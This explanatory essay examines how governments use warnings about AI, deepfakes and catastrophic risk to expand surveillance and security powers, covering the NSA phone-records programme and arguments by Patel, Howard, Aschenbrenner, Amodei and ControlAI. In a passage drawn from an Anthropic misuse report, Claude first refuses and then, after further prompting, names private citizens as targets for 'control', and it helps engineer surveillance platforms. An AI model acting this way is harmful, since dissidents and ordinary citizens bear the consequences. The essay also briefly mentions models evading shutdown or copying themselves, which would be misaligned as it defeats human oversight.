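# How governments use fears about AI and disinformation to expand security powers

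## How a warning becomes a power

Governments often justify new powers for their soldiers, police and spies by pointing to a danger. Over the past decade, these dangers have come to include disinformation (false information spread to deceive), deepfakes (realistic audio, images or video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to show an event that never happened) and AI itself. Officials have cited all three to seek more surveillance, more control over speech or, in some countries, a larger political role for the army. Some of these dangers are real, and some of the powers are a sensible response. Other powers extend far beyond the danger and affect reporters and opposition politicians.

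People who warn of catastrophic AI risk want governments to take the warning seriously, but they disagree about what governments will do with it. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or irreversible concentration of power, whether by accident, misuse or its own action. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) that competing accounts of AI risk can narrow the range of policies anyone considers.

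A state's security establishment consists of its armed forces, intelligence services, police, and interior or defence ministries. Capture occurs when a security establishment uses a warning about a threat to gain powers that go beyond the threat or serve another purpose.

### Securitization

The standard account of how a warning becomes a power comes from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they kept the traditional idea that security is about survival, but they asked how people turn a military, environmental, economic, societal or political issue into an urgent matter of life and death, rather than which threats a state faces. They called this process securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience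 accepts measures outside ordinary politics.

The process starts when a speaker claims that something valuable is in mortal danger. This "referent object" may be the state, the nation, the economy or a way of life. The speaker may be a politician, but police, intelligence services, border guards and the military also define threats, and they compete over whose knowledge and solution should prevail, according to E-International Relations, an academic website. Extraordinary measures become possible only if an audience accepts the claim. Buzan and Wæver's later definition, which Stritzel (2007) quotes, includes a call for "urgent and exceptional measures".

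Suppose an interior minister tells parliament that forged videos could wreck the next election, and asks for the power to shut websites without a court order. The minister is the speaker, the election is the thing in danger, parliament is the audience and the shutdown power is the extraordinary measure. The attempt at securitization succeeds only if parliament votes yes, in which case the minister's words have changed what the state may do. This is why the 1998 book treats securitization as a speech act, meaning that saying the words is itself an action. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes the book's comparison with betting, promising or naming a ship.

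The response also depends on who is said to be in danger. Describing a threat as one to the nation encourages that nation to build up its strength (national securitization), while describing it as one to all of humanity can encourage joint restraint (macrosecuritization).

Two parts of the scheme are hard to define in practice. One is the audience, which *The Audience in Securitization Theory* identifies as the component most in need of development. It could be voters, a legislature, a court or a handful of officials with security clearances, and persuading each is a very different task. The other is the word "extraordinary". In *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, Floyd offers a usable test for democracies: a measure is ordinary if existing, non-emergency legislation already permits it. Floyd concedes that the line is harder to draw in autocracies, where the test may be whether most reasonable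 people would call the measure exceptional, given the harm or violence involved.

The most common criticism of the theory is that it studies what people say about a threat but offers little help in judging whether the threat exists. Rataj notes that its founders did not set out to measure objective danger. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to judge whether a state is abusing a warning, because a minister who warns of a real coup looks much the same under the theory as one who invents a coup.

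Defenders of the theory can reply that the size of a danger does not determine how a state treats it. Heart disease kills far more Americans than terrorism does, yet nobody proposes suspending ordinary law to fight it. So something besides the death toll determines which dangers lead to exceptional powers, and researchers can identify it by studying speakers and audiences. This reply is sound, but anyone judging a particular law still has to check the facts about the danger.

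### Telling capture from a fair response

Critics of security laws often confuse three situations that should be judged differently. In the first, officials overstate the threat. They might tell the public that cloned voices are emptying bank accounts across the country when the police have recorded a few dozen cases. In the second, the fraud is as common as officials say, but the government takes excessive power in response. It might pass a law against "false information" that also covers criticism of the army. In the third, the threat is real and the new power is proportionate to it. An example would be a law that makes it a crime to impersonate someone for gain with a synthetic voice and leaves the rest to ordinary courts.

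Expanding security powers can amount to capture only if the threat is overstated or the powers are excessive, and even then it may not. Officials sometimes exaggerate because they are frightened, and legislators sometimes draft laws badly without anyone in the security establishment gaining from it. A proportionate response can expand the state's powers too, so new powers alone do not prove capture.

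Five questions help to sort one situation from another:

1. Did the security establishment want the power before anyone named the threat?
2. Does the legal definition reach further than the harm?
3. On whom has the state used the power?
4. Who can review the power, or end it?
5. What would a fitting response have looked like?

The question of whether a government already wanted the power matters most for judging cause and effect. A ministry might draft a censorship bill in 2015, fail to get it through parliament, and bring it back in 2023 with deepfakes as the reason. Without deepfakes, the ministry would still have wanted the bill and would probably have looked for another pretext. People who had warned publicly about deepfakes would bear much less responsibility for that law than if their warnings had given the ministry the idea of censorship. They would still bear some, because a pretext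 helps a government that lacks the votes, but their silence might only have delayed the law. The evidence of earlier demand is mostly in old documents, such as earlier bills, budget requests, and proposals that a lawyer turned down.

A legal definition sets out how far a power could reach, and the record of prosecutions or searches shows how far it has reached to date. The two can differ for years. Review matters because powers tend to outlast the emergency that prompted them. To show that a power is excessive, a critic must be able to describe a narrower one that would have dealt with the harm.

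### The American telephone records

A case that did not involve AI illustrates the questions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed which number had called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. President George W. Bush first authorised the collection in October 2001, saying that the attacks had created an extraordinary emergency, and renewed the authorisation every month or two. From May 2006 the telephone programme ran instead under an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. The public learned of it in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Much of what outsiders now know comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties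 Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The Board is an independent, bipartisan agency inside the executive branch, and its five members had access to classified files.

The NSA had wanted part of this before the September 11 attacks. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *NSA IG Report* (2009), a classified working draft, describes a proposal from 1999, when the agency was worried about terrorism around the turn of the millennium. Analysts would have traced chains of contacts through masked American telephone numbers to find foreign connections. In December 1999 the Justice Department told the agency that the law did not permit this. After the attacks, NSA staff revived the idea. The Vice President asked whether the agency could do more, and its director, General Michael Hayden, said it could not under its existing authorities.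 The Vice President's lawyer then drafted the new authorisation, and Hayden recalled no one from the Justice Department at any of the discussions he attended.

So the wish to trace calls through American numbers came before the attacks, which removed the obstacle. But the 1999 plan was much narrower than the programme that followed. It was aimed at terrorists and used records the agency already held, and it did not call for the whole country's records. "Pretext" describes the revival of the old idea better than it describes the later programme, whose scale owed a great deal to the real shock of the attacks.

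From 2006 the programme relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the counterterrorism law that Congress passed in 2001. Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to an authorised investigation. Government lawyers argued that analysts could find the few terrorist calls only if they held records of all calls, and that all the records were therefore relevant. Their memorandum is dated 23 May 2006, and a judge approved the request the next day without a written opinion. A majority of the Board concluded that this reading of "relevant" was circular and had no limit, and that Section 215 did not in any case authorise the NSA to collect anything. Two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed, calling the reading permissible and pointing out that more than a dozen federal judges had accepted it. Either way, the case exposes a weakness in Floyd's test,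 because lawyers were able to base an exceptional measure on an ordinary statute by secretly reinterpreting one word.

The NSA collected telephone records on nearly everyone and kept them for five years, but its analysts could search only for numbers with a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism. They could then follow contacts out to three steps. Even so, if every number has a hundred contacts, three steps from a single suspect can take in a million numbers. The agency also broke its own rules. In January 2009 Justice Department officials learned that an automated system had been checking incoming records against a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had met the standard of suspicion. The Board found no evidence of bad faith, and no sign that anyone at the NSA had used the records to harass or blackmail people or to single out particular groups. But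 it worried that such abuse could happen in the future, because of what American agencies had done earlier in the twentieth century.

After the Snowden disclosures, the intelligence agencies listed successes, twelve of which involved the telephone records. The Board sorted these twelve by how the records had helped, counting some cases more than once. In seven cases, the records added or confirmed details about suspects or plots that investigators already knew about. In five, they suggested that a suspect or plot abroad had no American connection. In four, they gave the FBI quick leads during an urgent investigation, but none of these leads helped to disrupt an attack. In one, they arguably identified an unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, who had sent money to the Somali group Al Shabaab and whom the FBI had investigated once before. The Board could not find "a single instance involving a threat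 to the United States" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

Throughout this period, investigators could use a subpoena or a similar order to demand the records of a particular number from a telephone company. Officials had argued that bulk collection might have exposed one of the September 11 hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, who in early 2000 was calling an Al Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The Board answered that the NSA already knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked the companies who in the United States was in contact with it. Targeted requests can take days and normally show only a suspect's direct contacts, and the companies had to keep records for only eighteen months. The Board acknowledged these limits but saw no case in which the extra speed, breadth or history of bulk collection had produced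 a concrete result that investigators could not have got otherwise.

Brand's dissent contains the best argument for keeping the programme. She wrote that a programme meant for rare disasters may not show its worth until the next large plot, so a record of few successes so far is a poor way to judge it. The argument has some merit, but it could justify keeping almost any power forever, since no number of years without a success would count against it. The majority also pointed out that the programme had given no warning of three attempted attacks. The members split three to two on ending it, but all five recommended limiting it immediately by following contacts to two steps instead of three and keeping records for three years instead of five. They also agreed that the threat of terrorism was real. On that evidence, the programme was an excessive response to a real threat, and it counts as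 capture even though nobody has shown that the people running it acted in bad faith.

The bulk programme was also very hard to stop. Officials had briefed key members of Congress and the secret court's presiding judge, but the court heard only the government's side, and the telephone companies could not tell anyone about the orders they received. Section 215 had a sunset clause, which ends a legal power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. But when Congress publicly debated the renewal in early 2006, nobody mentioned that government lawyers were planning to rest the bulk programme on the renewed text. The audience that had accepted the warning about terrorism therefore had no chance to accept or refuse this measure. Congress ended the programme only in 2015, two years after the leak, with the USA Freedom Act. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board explained in a later report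 that the law barred bulk collection under the business-records power but still let the government obtain call records on easier terms than other business records.

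## The view that catastrophic-risk warnings arm the state

Many people who warn of catastrophic AI risk want governments to license the most capable models or limit the supply of chips used to train them. Their critics fear that governments will use those powers, and the language of the warnings, against companies and citizens who have done nothing dangerous. The critics disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some think it could kill everyone but worry that these controls would be as bad, while others regard talk of extinction as speculation.

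### The falling cost of surveillance

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that AI will soon make mass surveillance cheap. Patel, a podcast host who interviews AI researchers, wrote the essay in March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. He starts from the law, under which American agencies can obtain in bulk, without a warrant, much of the data that people give to banks, phone companies and email providers. Patel overstates this when he writes that such data has no constitutional protection. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location history, though plenty of other data is still available without one. Patel thinks the real protection has been that agencies lacked the staff to watch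 every camera or read every message, a shortage that AI removes.

Patel illustrates this with the country's security cameras, which he puts at 100 million. If a model looks at one frame from each camera every ten seconds, it processes about 3.15 million frames per camera a year. At 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the units of data by which developers price a model's work), that is about 3.15 billion tokens. He assumes a price of ten cents per million tokens, which he says is enough for a fairly good open-source model that can read images. Processing one camera's footage then costs about $315 a year, and processing footage from all 100 million costs about $31.5 billion, which he rounds to $30 billion.

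The US government could afford that now, though the expense would be significant. Patel's argument depends more on his assumption that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year, which would reduce the bill to about $3 billion after one year, $300 million after two and $3 million by 2030. At that point, he writes, watching the whole country might cost less than remodelling the White House.

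Other measurements suggest that tenfold is a reasonable guess. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen 13-fold a year. But the rate varies widely between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports annual falls of about 24-fold on one mathematics benchmark and about 3-fold on another. At the slower rate, reading every camera would still cost roughly $290 million in 2030. Prices fall fastest when an ability is new and more slowly after about two years, according to *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a summary of the same research by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Models have been able to describe a street scene for some time, so Patel's price may fall more slowly than the headline figure suggests.

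His other assumptions matter less. If the model looked at a frame every second instead of every ten, the bill would rise tenfold, but a tenfold annual fall in price would cancel that out in a year. His omissions are more serious. The estimate covers only the images fed into the model. It excludes the notes the model produces, the storage and transmission of the footage, and the legal or practical work of getting access to cameras that belong to shops and householders. There is no reason to expect those costs to fall tenfold a year. A description of a frame also doesn't identify the person in it. The calculation shows convincingly that the cost of reading footage will soon stop protecting anyone, but it is a poor guide to what a working surveillance system would cost.

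### Governments that needed no warning

Some governments are already saving labour in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes users whose accounts the company banned. One was probably an independent consultant in Bamako who worked with Mali's state intelligence service. This one user relied on Claude for most of the engineering of a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the user had the warrant requirement removed from the part of the software that writes a dossier on any phone number.

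In China, a religious-affairs intelligence unit shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. A local state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI for daily briefings about dissidents abroad. In another case in China, Claude refused to produce a report for suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control", which can mean interrogation or close monitoring. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

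These cases are good evidence that AI can replace the staff whose scarcity, Patel thought, had protected people. They are weaker evidence of how common the practice is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and can see only what its own customers do.

Anthropic's findings also support a reply to those who blame the warnings, which is that the surveillance happens with or without them. In nearly every case, Anthropic found state-aligned operators pursuing the same dissidents and diaspora communities that their governments had pursued before. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing its targets. The demand already existed, and governments in Bamako and Tehran did not need warnings about human extinction to act on it. Banning the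 account halted the consultant's design work on the Malian platform, but the system runs on local models and remained in place. Klein has also seen banned or frustrated users move to open-source models.

Patel's own reasoning supports the same conclusion. He expects that by 2028 a government could ignore the leading companies' refusals and run an open-source model good enough to take notes on a camera feed. If so, cheap surveillance would arrive even if every AI researcher had kept quiet about catastrophe. This argument is strongest for countries whose security services already do much as they like. Where officials need a vote in parliament or a judge's approval, a frightening warning could still help them get it.

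### Words a government can stretch

Patel, in a separate argument, does blame the warnings, or at least the laws that the people issuing them want. He expects AI to do nearly all the work of the army, the government and private business within twenty years. A would-be despot would then want control over AI more than any other power. Patel argues that regulators would hand such a leader that control, "a fully loaded bazooka" in his phrase, if they based laws on the current discussion of AI risk. Officials could make phrases such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk" and "autonomy risk" mean whatever they wanted.

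In Patel's examples, officials could call a model manipulative if it told users that the president's tariffs were a mistake, or a threat to national security if it refused to help with mass surveillance. They could say that it posed an autonomy risk if its developer had trained it to refuse unlawful orders. As a precedent, he cites the government's reading of "relevant" in the NSA's telephone programme.

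Patel's other evidence is harder to interpret. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon threatened to use both a 2018 power meant to keep Huawei components out of military hardware and the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War. Patel asks what the same officials would do with a law aimed directly at AI. But a government that can already coerce an AI company with a Korean War statute may not gain much from a new one. How much it would gain depends on what the law does. A duty to report accidents would add little to these powers, but a licence that every developer needed before releasing a model would add a lot, since officials could block a product because they disliked its answers. Patel's argument is therefore strong against broad licensing but much weaker against regulation in general.

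He more or less concedes this. He accepts that there will be some government regulation of AI, and that rules could help companies that want to take expensive precautions but fear that competitors will undercut them. He admits he does not know how to design a regulator that would not tempt a despot. He would ban particular destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and outlaw the government's use of AI for mass surveillance and censorship. He agrees that if a single developer were on course to build an unbeatable robot army, leaving that army in private hands would be unacceptable. But he expects many companies to compete at every level of the industry, so readers who expect one company to pull far ahead will find his case less persuasive.

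Politicians have taken up warnings about catastrophic risk from AI. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that the story is nonetheless shaping policy and closing off other options. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction to the European Parliament. A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required safety tests for AI models, set up an oversight board and made large companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Neither the speech nor the bill gave an army, a police force or an intelligence service new powers, so Patel's argument is still only a prediction in these cases.

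### Controlling the chips

Some people who take the risk of extinction seriously oppose drastic measures to prevent it. Advocates of slowing AI down often present a choice between a large risk of catastrophe and a delay with almost no long-term downside. Their opponents answer that how much harm the delay does depends on how it is enforced.

Some of the measures proposed to prevent an AI catastrophe are severe. David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor who helped establish Britain's AI Safety Institute, thinks human extinction is more likely than not unless governments change course. Interviewed by Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he calls for enforceable international limits on what AI can do. He has suggested that the most robust way to stop the AI race would be to stop making advanced AI chips. Governments, above all those of the United States and China,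 would be mainly responsible for enforcement.

Governments can track uranium without threatening anyone's freedom because it has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can follow the fuel without monitoring the people who use the electricity. Supporters of controls on AI chips often compare the chips to uranium, but chips do many kinds of legitimate work, and nobody knows a technical way to identify dangerous computations while keeping the others private. A strict regime would therefore intrude on everyone's computing, and whoever ran it would control a resource that the whole economy needed. When democracies are already weakening, a leader could use that control to establish a permanent dictatorship, which might involve so much suffering that it would be worse than extinction.

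The conclusion is only that people should weigh the danger of a control regime against the danger it is supposed to prevent, which is compatible with export controls and with rules that make chip sellers identify their customers. The claim that strict controls lead to surveillance of everyone is more doubtful. Governments could limit the largest data centres, or halt production at the few factories that can make the most advanced chips, without monitoring most computer users. Controls would have to be much more intrusive if people could train dangerous models on ordinary hardware, which gets easier as methods improve. So the argument is weak against a short pause enforced at the factories, but stronger against a ban that has to last for decades.

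The worry about ordinary hardware goes back at least to July 2023, when the AI researcher Jeremy Howard published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He attacked a white paper that proposed standards and licences for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Howard argued that no general-purpose tool, not even a pen, can be made incapable of harm, so a regulator could prevent misuse only by keeping the full models from the public and letting people use them through narrow services such as ChatGPT. In his view, a few companies would keep full access and extend their lead, and the board that issued licences might become the most powerful group in the world. Enforcement would also have to reach home computers, because volunteers could link them over the internet to train a model. Howard quotes Yo Shavit, who studied ways of monitoring chips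 and thought that policing personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

Howard concluded that governments should regulate how people use AI but not its development. He wrote that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", since a model does nothing until someone uses it. This is the least convincing part of the essay. Developers use a model when they test it, and their staff may work with it for months before the public does, so an accident or a theft could happen before any release. Howard also relied on legal liability to discourage misuse, but the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent a disaster so severe that no courts would remain to hear the case. His warning about concentrated power is more convincing, and it applies to companies as much as to states.

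Howard supposed that AI might become dangerously powerful, and argued that licensing would then make matters worse. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects that premise. In 2025 he argued that belief in artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can match people across the full range of mental work, invites sweeping control over all information technology. On this reasoning, an official who pictures AI as a single mind that might escape will want authority over everything it could run on, including chips, networks, data and software. But AI can be dangerous without matching people at everything. The software that one consultant built in Mali with Claude's help threatens Malian dissidents whether or not Claude counts as generally intelligent. Mueller's warning about overbroad control would also hold even if he were wrong about the technology.

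### Lower standards for military AI

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that talk of an arms race with China and of "speculative" existential risk has weakened the safety standards for military AI. They fear that the state will put unreliable AI into its weapons and defence systems, whereas the critics discussed so far fear that it will gain too much control over AI.

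They start with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal study of technological risk. Starr wanted societies to decide how much danger they would accept from a technology before judging whether it was safe enough. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. He also thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure the risks and the public's representatives should decide which to accept.

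Governments have not agreed on such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and organisations concerned with "AI safety" have filled the gap with their own standards, while presenting rapid military adoption as the way to stay ahead of China. They use the term "safety revisionism" to describe how these groups have borrowed terms from safety engineering and changed their meaning. An engineer calls a system safe if it does not harm people or its surroundings. In discussions of AI, "safety" often refers instead to how well a model follows human intentions, or even to how capable it is. A model can do well on either measure and still fail too often for use in a weapon. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that military AI should have to meet the thresholds that already apply to other defence systems.

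That conclusion is sensible, and it does not depend on their account of how standards fell. An unreliable targeting system is no safer because a rival has one too. But the account conflates two arguments that can support opposite policies. Someone who wants to beat China has a reason to rush AI into service, while someone who fears losing control of AI has a reason to keep it away from weapons. Defence officials who want to move fast can justify doing so by citing competition with China alone. To show that warnings of extinction lowered standards, a critic would need to find a military programme that officials approved under a weaker test because they believed those warnings, and would have rejected if they had worried only about China.

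## The view that safety needs the security state

Some people share many of the fears that Patel and Howard describe and still want the military and intelligence agencies involved in AI. They think only states, not companies, can keep foreign spies away from the most capable models, test those models against classified knowledge about weapons, and make competing companies obey rules.

### Theft, secrets and enforcement

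Training an AI model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A foreign intelligence service that copied the weights could run the model on its own chips, remove the safeguards and avoid the cost of training. A company can encrypt the weights and guard the building, but the foreign service can still bribe an engineer, threaten the engineer's family or tamper with equipment before it arrives. Governments have defences that companies lack, including security vetting and spies who may hear of an operation in advance.

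The case for secret testing is clearest with nuclear weapons. Engineers at an AI company who ask their model how to build a warhead cannot tell whether its answer would work, and the people who know are not allowed to tell them. Anthropic therefore began in 2024 to let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear arsenal, test Claude in a classified setting. They later built a filter together that flags dangerous conversations about nuclear technology.

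The case for enforcement rests on the claim, which Patel concedes, that careless competitors can undercut a careful company unless a government imposes rules on all of them.

These jobs call for different parts of the state. Testing models for nuclear risks requires people with security clearances, but a small team can do it and report only whether a model passed. Protecting model weights requires advice and warnings from intelligence agencies, which can provide both without running the company. Enforcement requires a law and inspectors, and civilian agencies already enforce rules on aircraft and medicines. The argument shows that AI safety needs the state, but it supports a much smaller role for the security establishment.

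### A national project, or threats of sabotage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had recently dismissed from its safety research team, made the first full case for giving the security state a large role in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He extrapolated from growth in computing power and improvements in training methods, and thought it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Companies could then run vast numbers of these automated researchers, which might make ten years' progress in one year and soon produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He argued that the first country to have it would gain an overwhelming military advantage. But he wrote that the companies developing it protected their secrets about as well as an ordinary technology start-up does.

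He concluded that the US government would take charge by about 2027 or 2028, in an effort he compared with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Companies might still do much of the work, as Lockheed Martin does for the Pentagon. He did not find government control attractive, but he preferred elected leaders, courts and a military chain of command to a chief executive with the same power.

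The most original part of Aschenbrenner's argument is the link between secrecy and safety. If the United States is two years ahead of China, it can spend some of that time making a dangerous system safe. Theft of the model's weights can cut that lead overnight to two months, which is too short to spare any time for safety. This is a good reason to protect the weights, but a weaker reason to expect safety from a national project, because a government with a lead may prefer to extend it rather than use it for safety work. Critics also reply that announcing a race makes one more likely.

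His trust in constitutional checks is harder to defend. Those checks did not end the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records until a leak exposed it, and a superintelligence project would be at least as secret.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rejected the Manhattan Project model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that China would notice a US project of this kind and try to stop it before the United States gained the power to dominate China. It could steal the results, launch cyberattacks on the data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project.

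They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. Each government would refrain from a bid for dominance because it expected the other to sabotage the attempt. To stabilise the standoff, they proposed that governments state in advance which projects would provoke which responses, and that they build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Alongside deterrence, they proposed tight control of chips and model weights, to keep both from terrorists, and more domestic chip production.

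Unlike a national project, deterrence does not depend on one country winning. But a missile launch is visible, whereas a breakthrough inside a data centre might look like routine work from outside. Spies could miss it, or a rival country could bomb a harmless project by mistake. Destroying a building would also leave the researchers alive, and a copy of the weights might survive elsewhere. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) examines a world in which countries slow AI development through sabotage and deterrence, and finds the risk of catastrophe there unacceptable. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers extinction likely by default, favours building the means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. Even so, it appeals to the American national security community to help build them.

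### Amodei's limits on the state

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to both equip and restrain the security establishment. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser would fear from it. One answer is that a dictator might own it. Dictators now depend on people, who sometimes refuse orders, and drones and surveillance software would carry out those orders without that risk.

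Amodei is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, and would stop sales of chips and chipmaking machines to China. He thinks democracies can resist autocracies that have AI only if they have it too, which is why Anthropic supplies American and allied intelligence and defence agencies. But he also lists democratic governments among the dangers, comparing armed democracies to an immune system, which can attack the body it protects. Safeguards normally stop soldiers and spies from turning on the public, but AI could bypass these because so few people are needed to operate it.

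He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in "all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He treats mass surveillance at home and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate. Fully autonomous weapons are harder to judge because they have helped to defend Ukraine or soon might, so he asks for caution and for oversight by more than the executive. His greatest fear about them is that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

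Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published later in 2026, turns these limits into proposals. He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, including by the police, and put those used abroad under the oversight of courts and legislatures as well as commanders. He would also bar agencies from buying Americans' data from private companies for bulk analysis. Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution or a regulator's penalty, would have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

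For the models themselves, Amodei proposes something like the Federal Aviation Administration, the civilian agency that certifies American aircraft. If a model was trained with more than a set amount of computing power, independent testers would examine it for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model only on those grounds, with protections against political favouritism. He welcomed the Trump administration's executive order on AI as a smaller step in the same direction.

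This is a serious answer to Patel's fear that officials will stretch legal terms, since a minister would struggle to present criticism of tariffs as a biological weapon. "Loss of control" is easier to stretch, because officials could apply it to a model that refused an unlawful order, which is one of Patel's own examples. The testers would have to define it by what a model does, such as evading shutdown or copying itself to other computers, and exclude ordinary refusals.

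Amodei has a stake in these proposals. Blocking chip sales to China weakens Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a large company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a small one that has just crossed the threshold. Quartz observed that the January essay also reads as a "positioning statement". Amodei acknowledges part of the problem by listing AI companies among possible usurpers and asking for scrutiny of their ties to government. The tests would also bind Anthropic, so self-interest does not fully explain his position. A bigger problem is that a supplier cannot enforce its own limits on an army. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with wartime production powers in early 2026, the legal protections Amodei wanted did not yet exist.

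### Telling lawmakers plainly

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, says most legislators have never heard that AI might cause human extinction. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, by the person who devised the group's method, blames safety organisations for this. It argues that they avoided the subject with politicians because they thought it would sound too strange, which gave companies years to shape the debate.

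On this view, a danger will enter politics even if the people worried about it keep quiet, and someone else will then describe it first. There is evidence for this in Britain. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza and a co-author, 2026) counts at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Google and its DeepMind laboratory had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry combined. Such meetings are a normal part of government, but they show that ministers are more likely to hear the industry's account of AI than anyone else's.

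ControlAI briefs politicians one at a time and asks them to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction, says superintelligence "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. She met the politicians themselves in 126 of them and only their staff in the rest. Early advisers had told her that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction".

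By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, according to lgonza. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Nearly half of those who had not already backed the campaign did so after a meeting. Members of a group that some ControlAI staff founded wrote the assessment, so its praise for the campaign should be discounted somewhat, but the signatures are public.

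The figures refute the claim that politicians cannot bear to hear about extinction, but they are weaker evidence of what politicians will do. About 46 members of the House of Commons had signed, or 7% of its 650 seats, and signing requires little of them. One reader of *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* looked up five of these MPs and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence.

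Some supporters have since gone further. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that in September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government told them that a ban was not the right approach.

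An earlier proposal by Sobel shows how a warning about extinction can lead to a security power. In March 2026 he and other MPs tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. As lgonza describes it, an emergency would be a situation with a reasonable likelihood of severe harm to human life on a large scale, large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to national security. The first two grounds are fairly specific, but the third could cover a great deal, since governments often say that a leak or an embarrassing publication damages national security. The Commons had not considered the amendment by May, so the third ground is a fault in a draft, and ControlAI could remove it without weakening the response to a real disaster.

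The campaign also alternates between two ideas of who is in danger. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, the group's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), wants a coalition of countries to treat superintelligence as a threat to their national security and restrain it with inspections and sanctions, as they do with nuclear weapons. Browne (2026), a former defence secretary who supports the campaign, argues that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. Both use the language of national security to argue for joint restraint. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean formal recognition of the threat, guardrails, and serious investment in Britain's own AI. That investment is compatible with a ban on superintelligence, but a defence ministry could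 easily fund British AI without pursuing the ban.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

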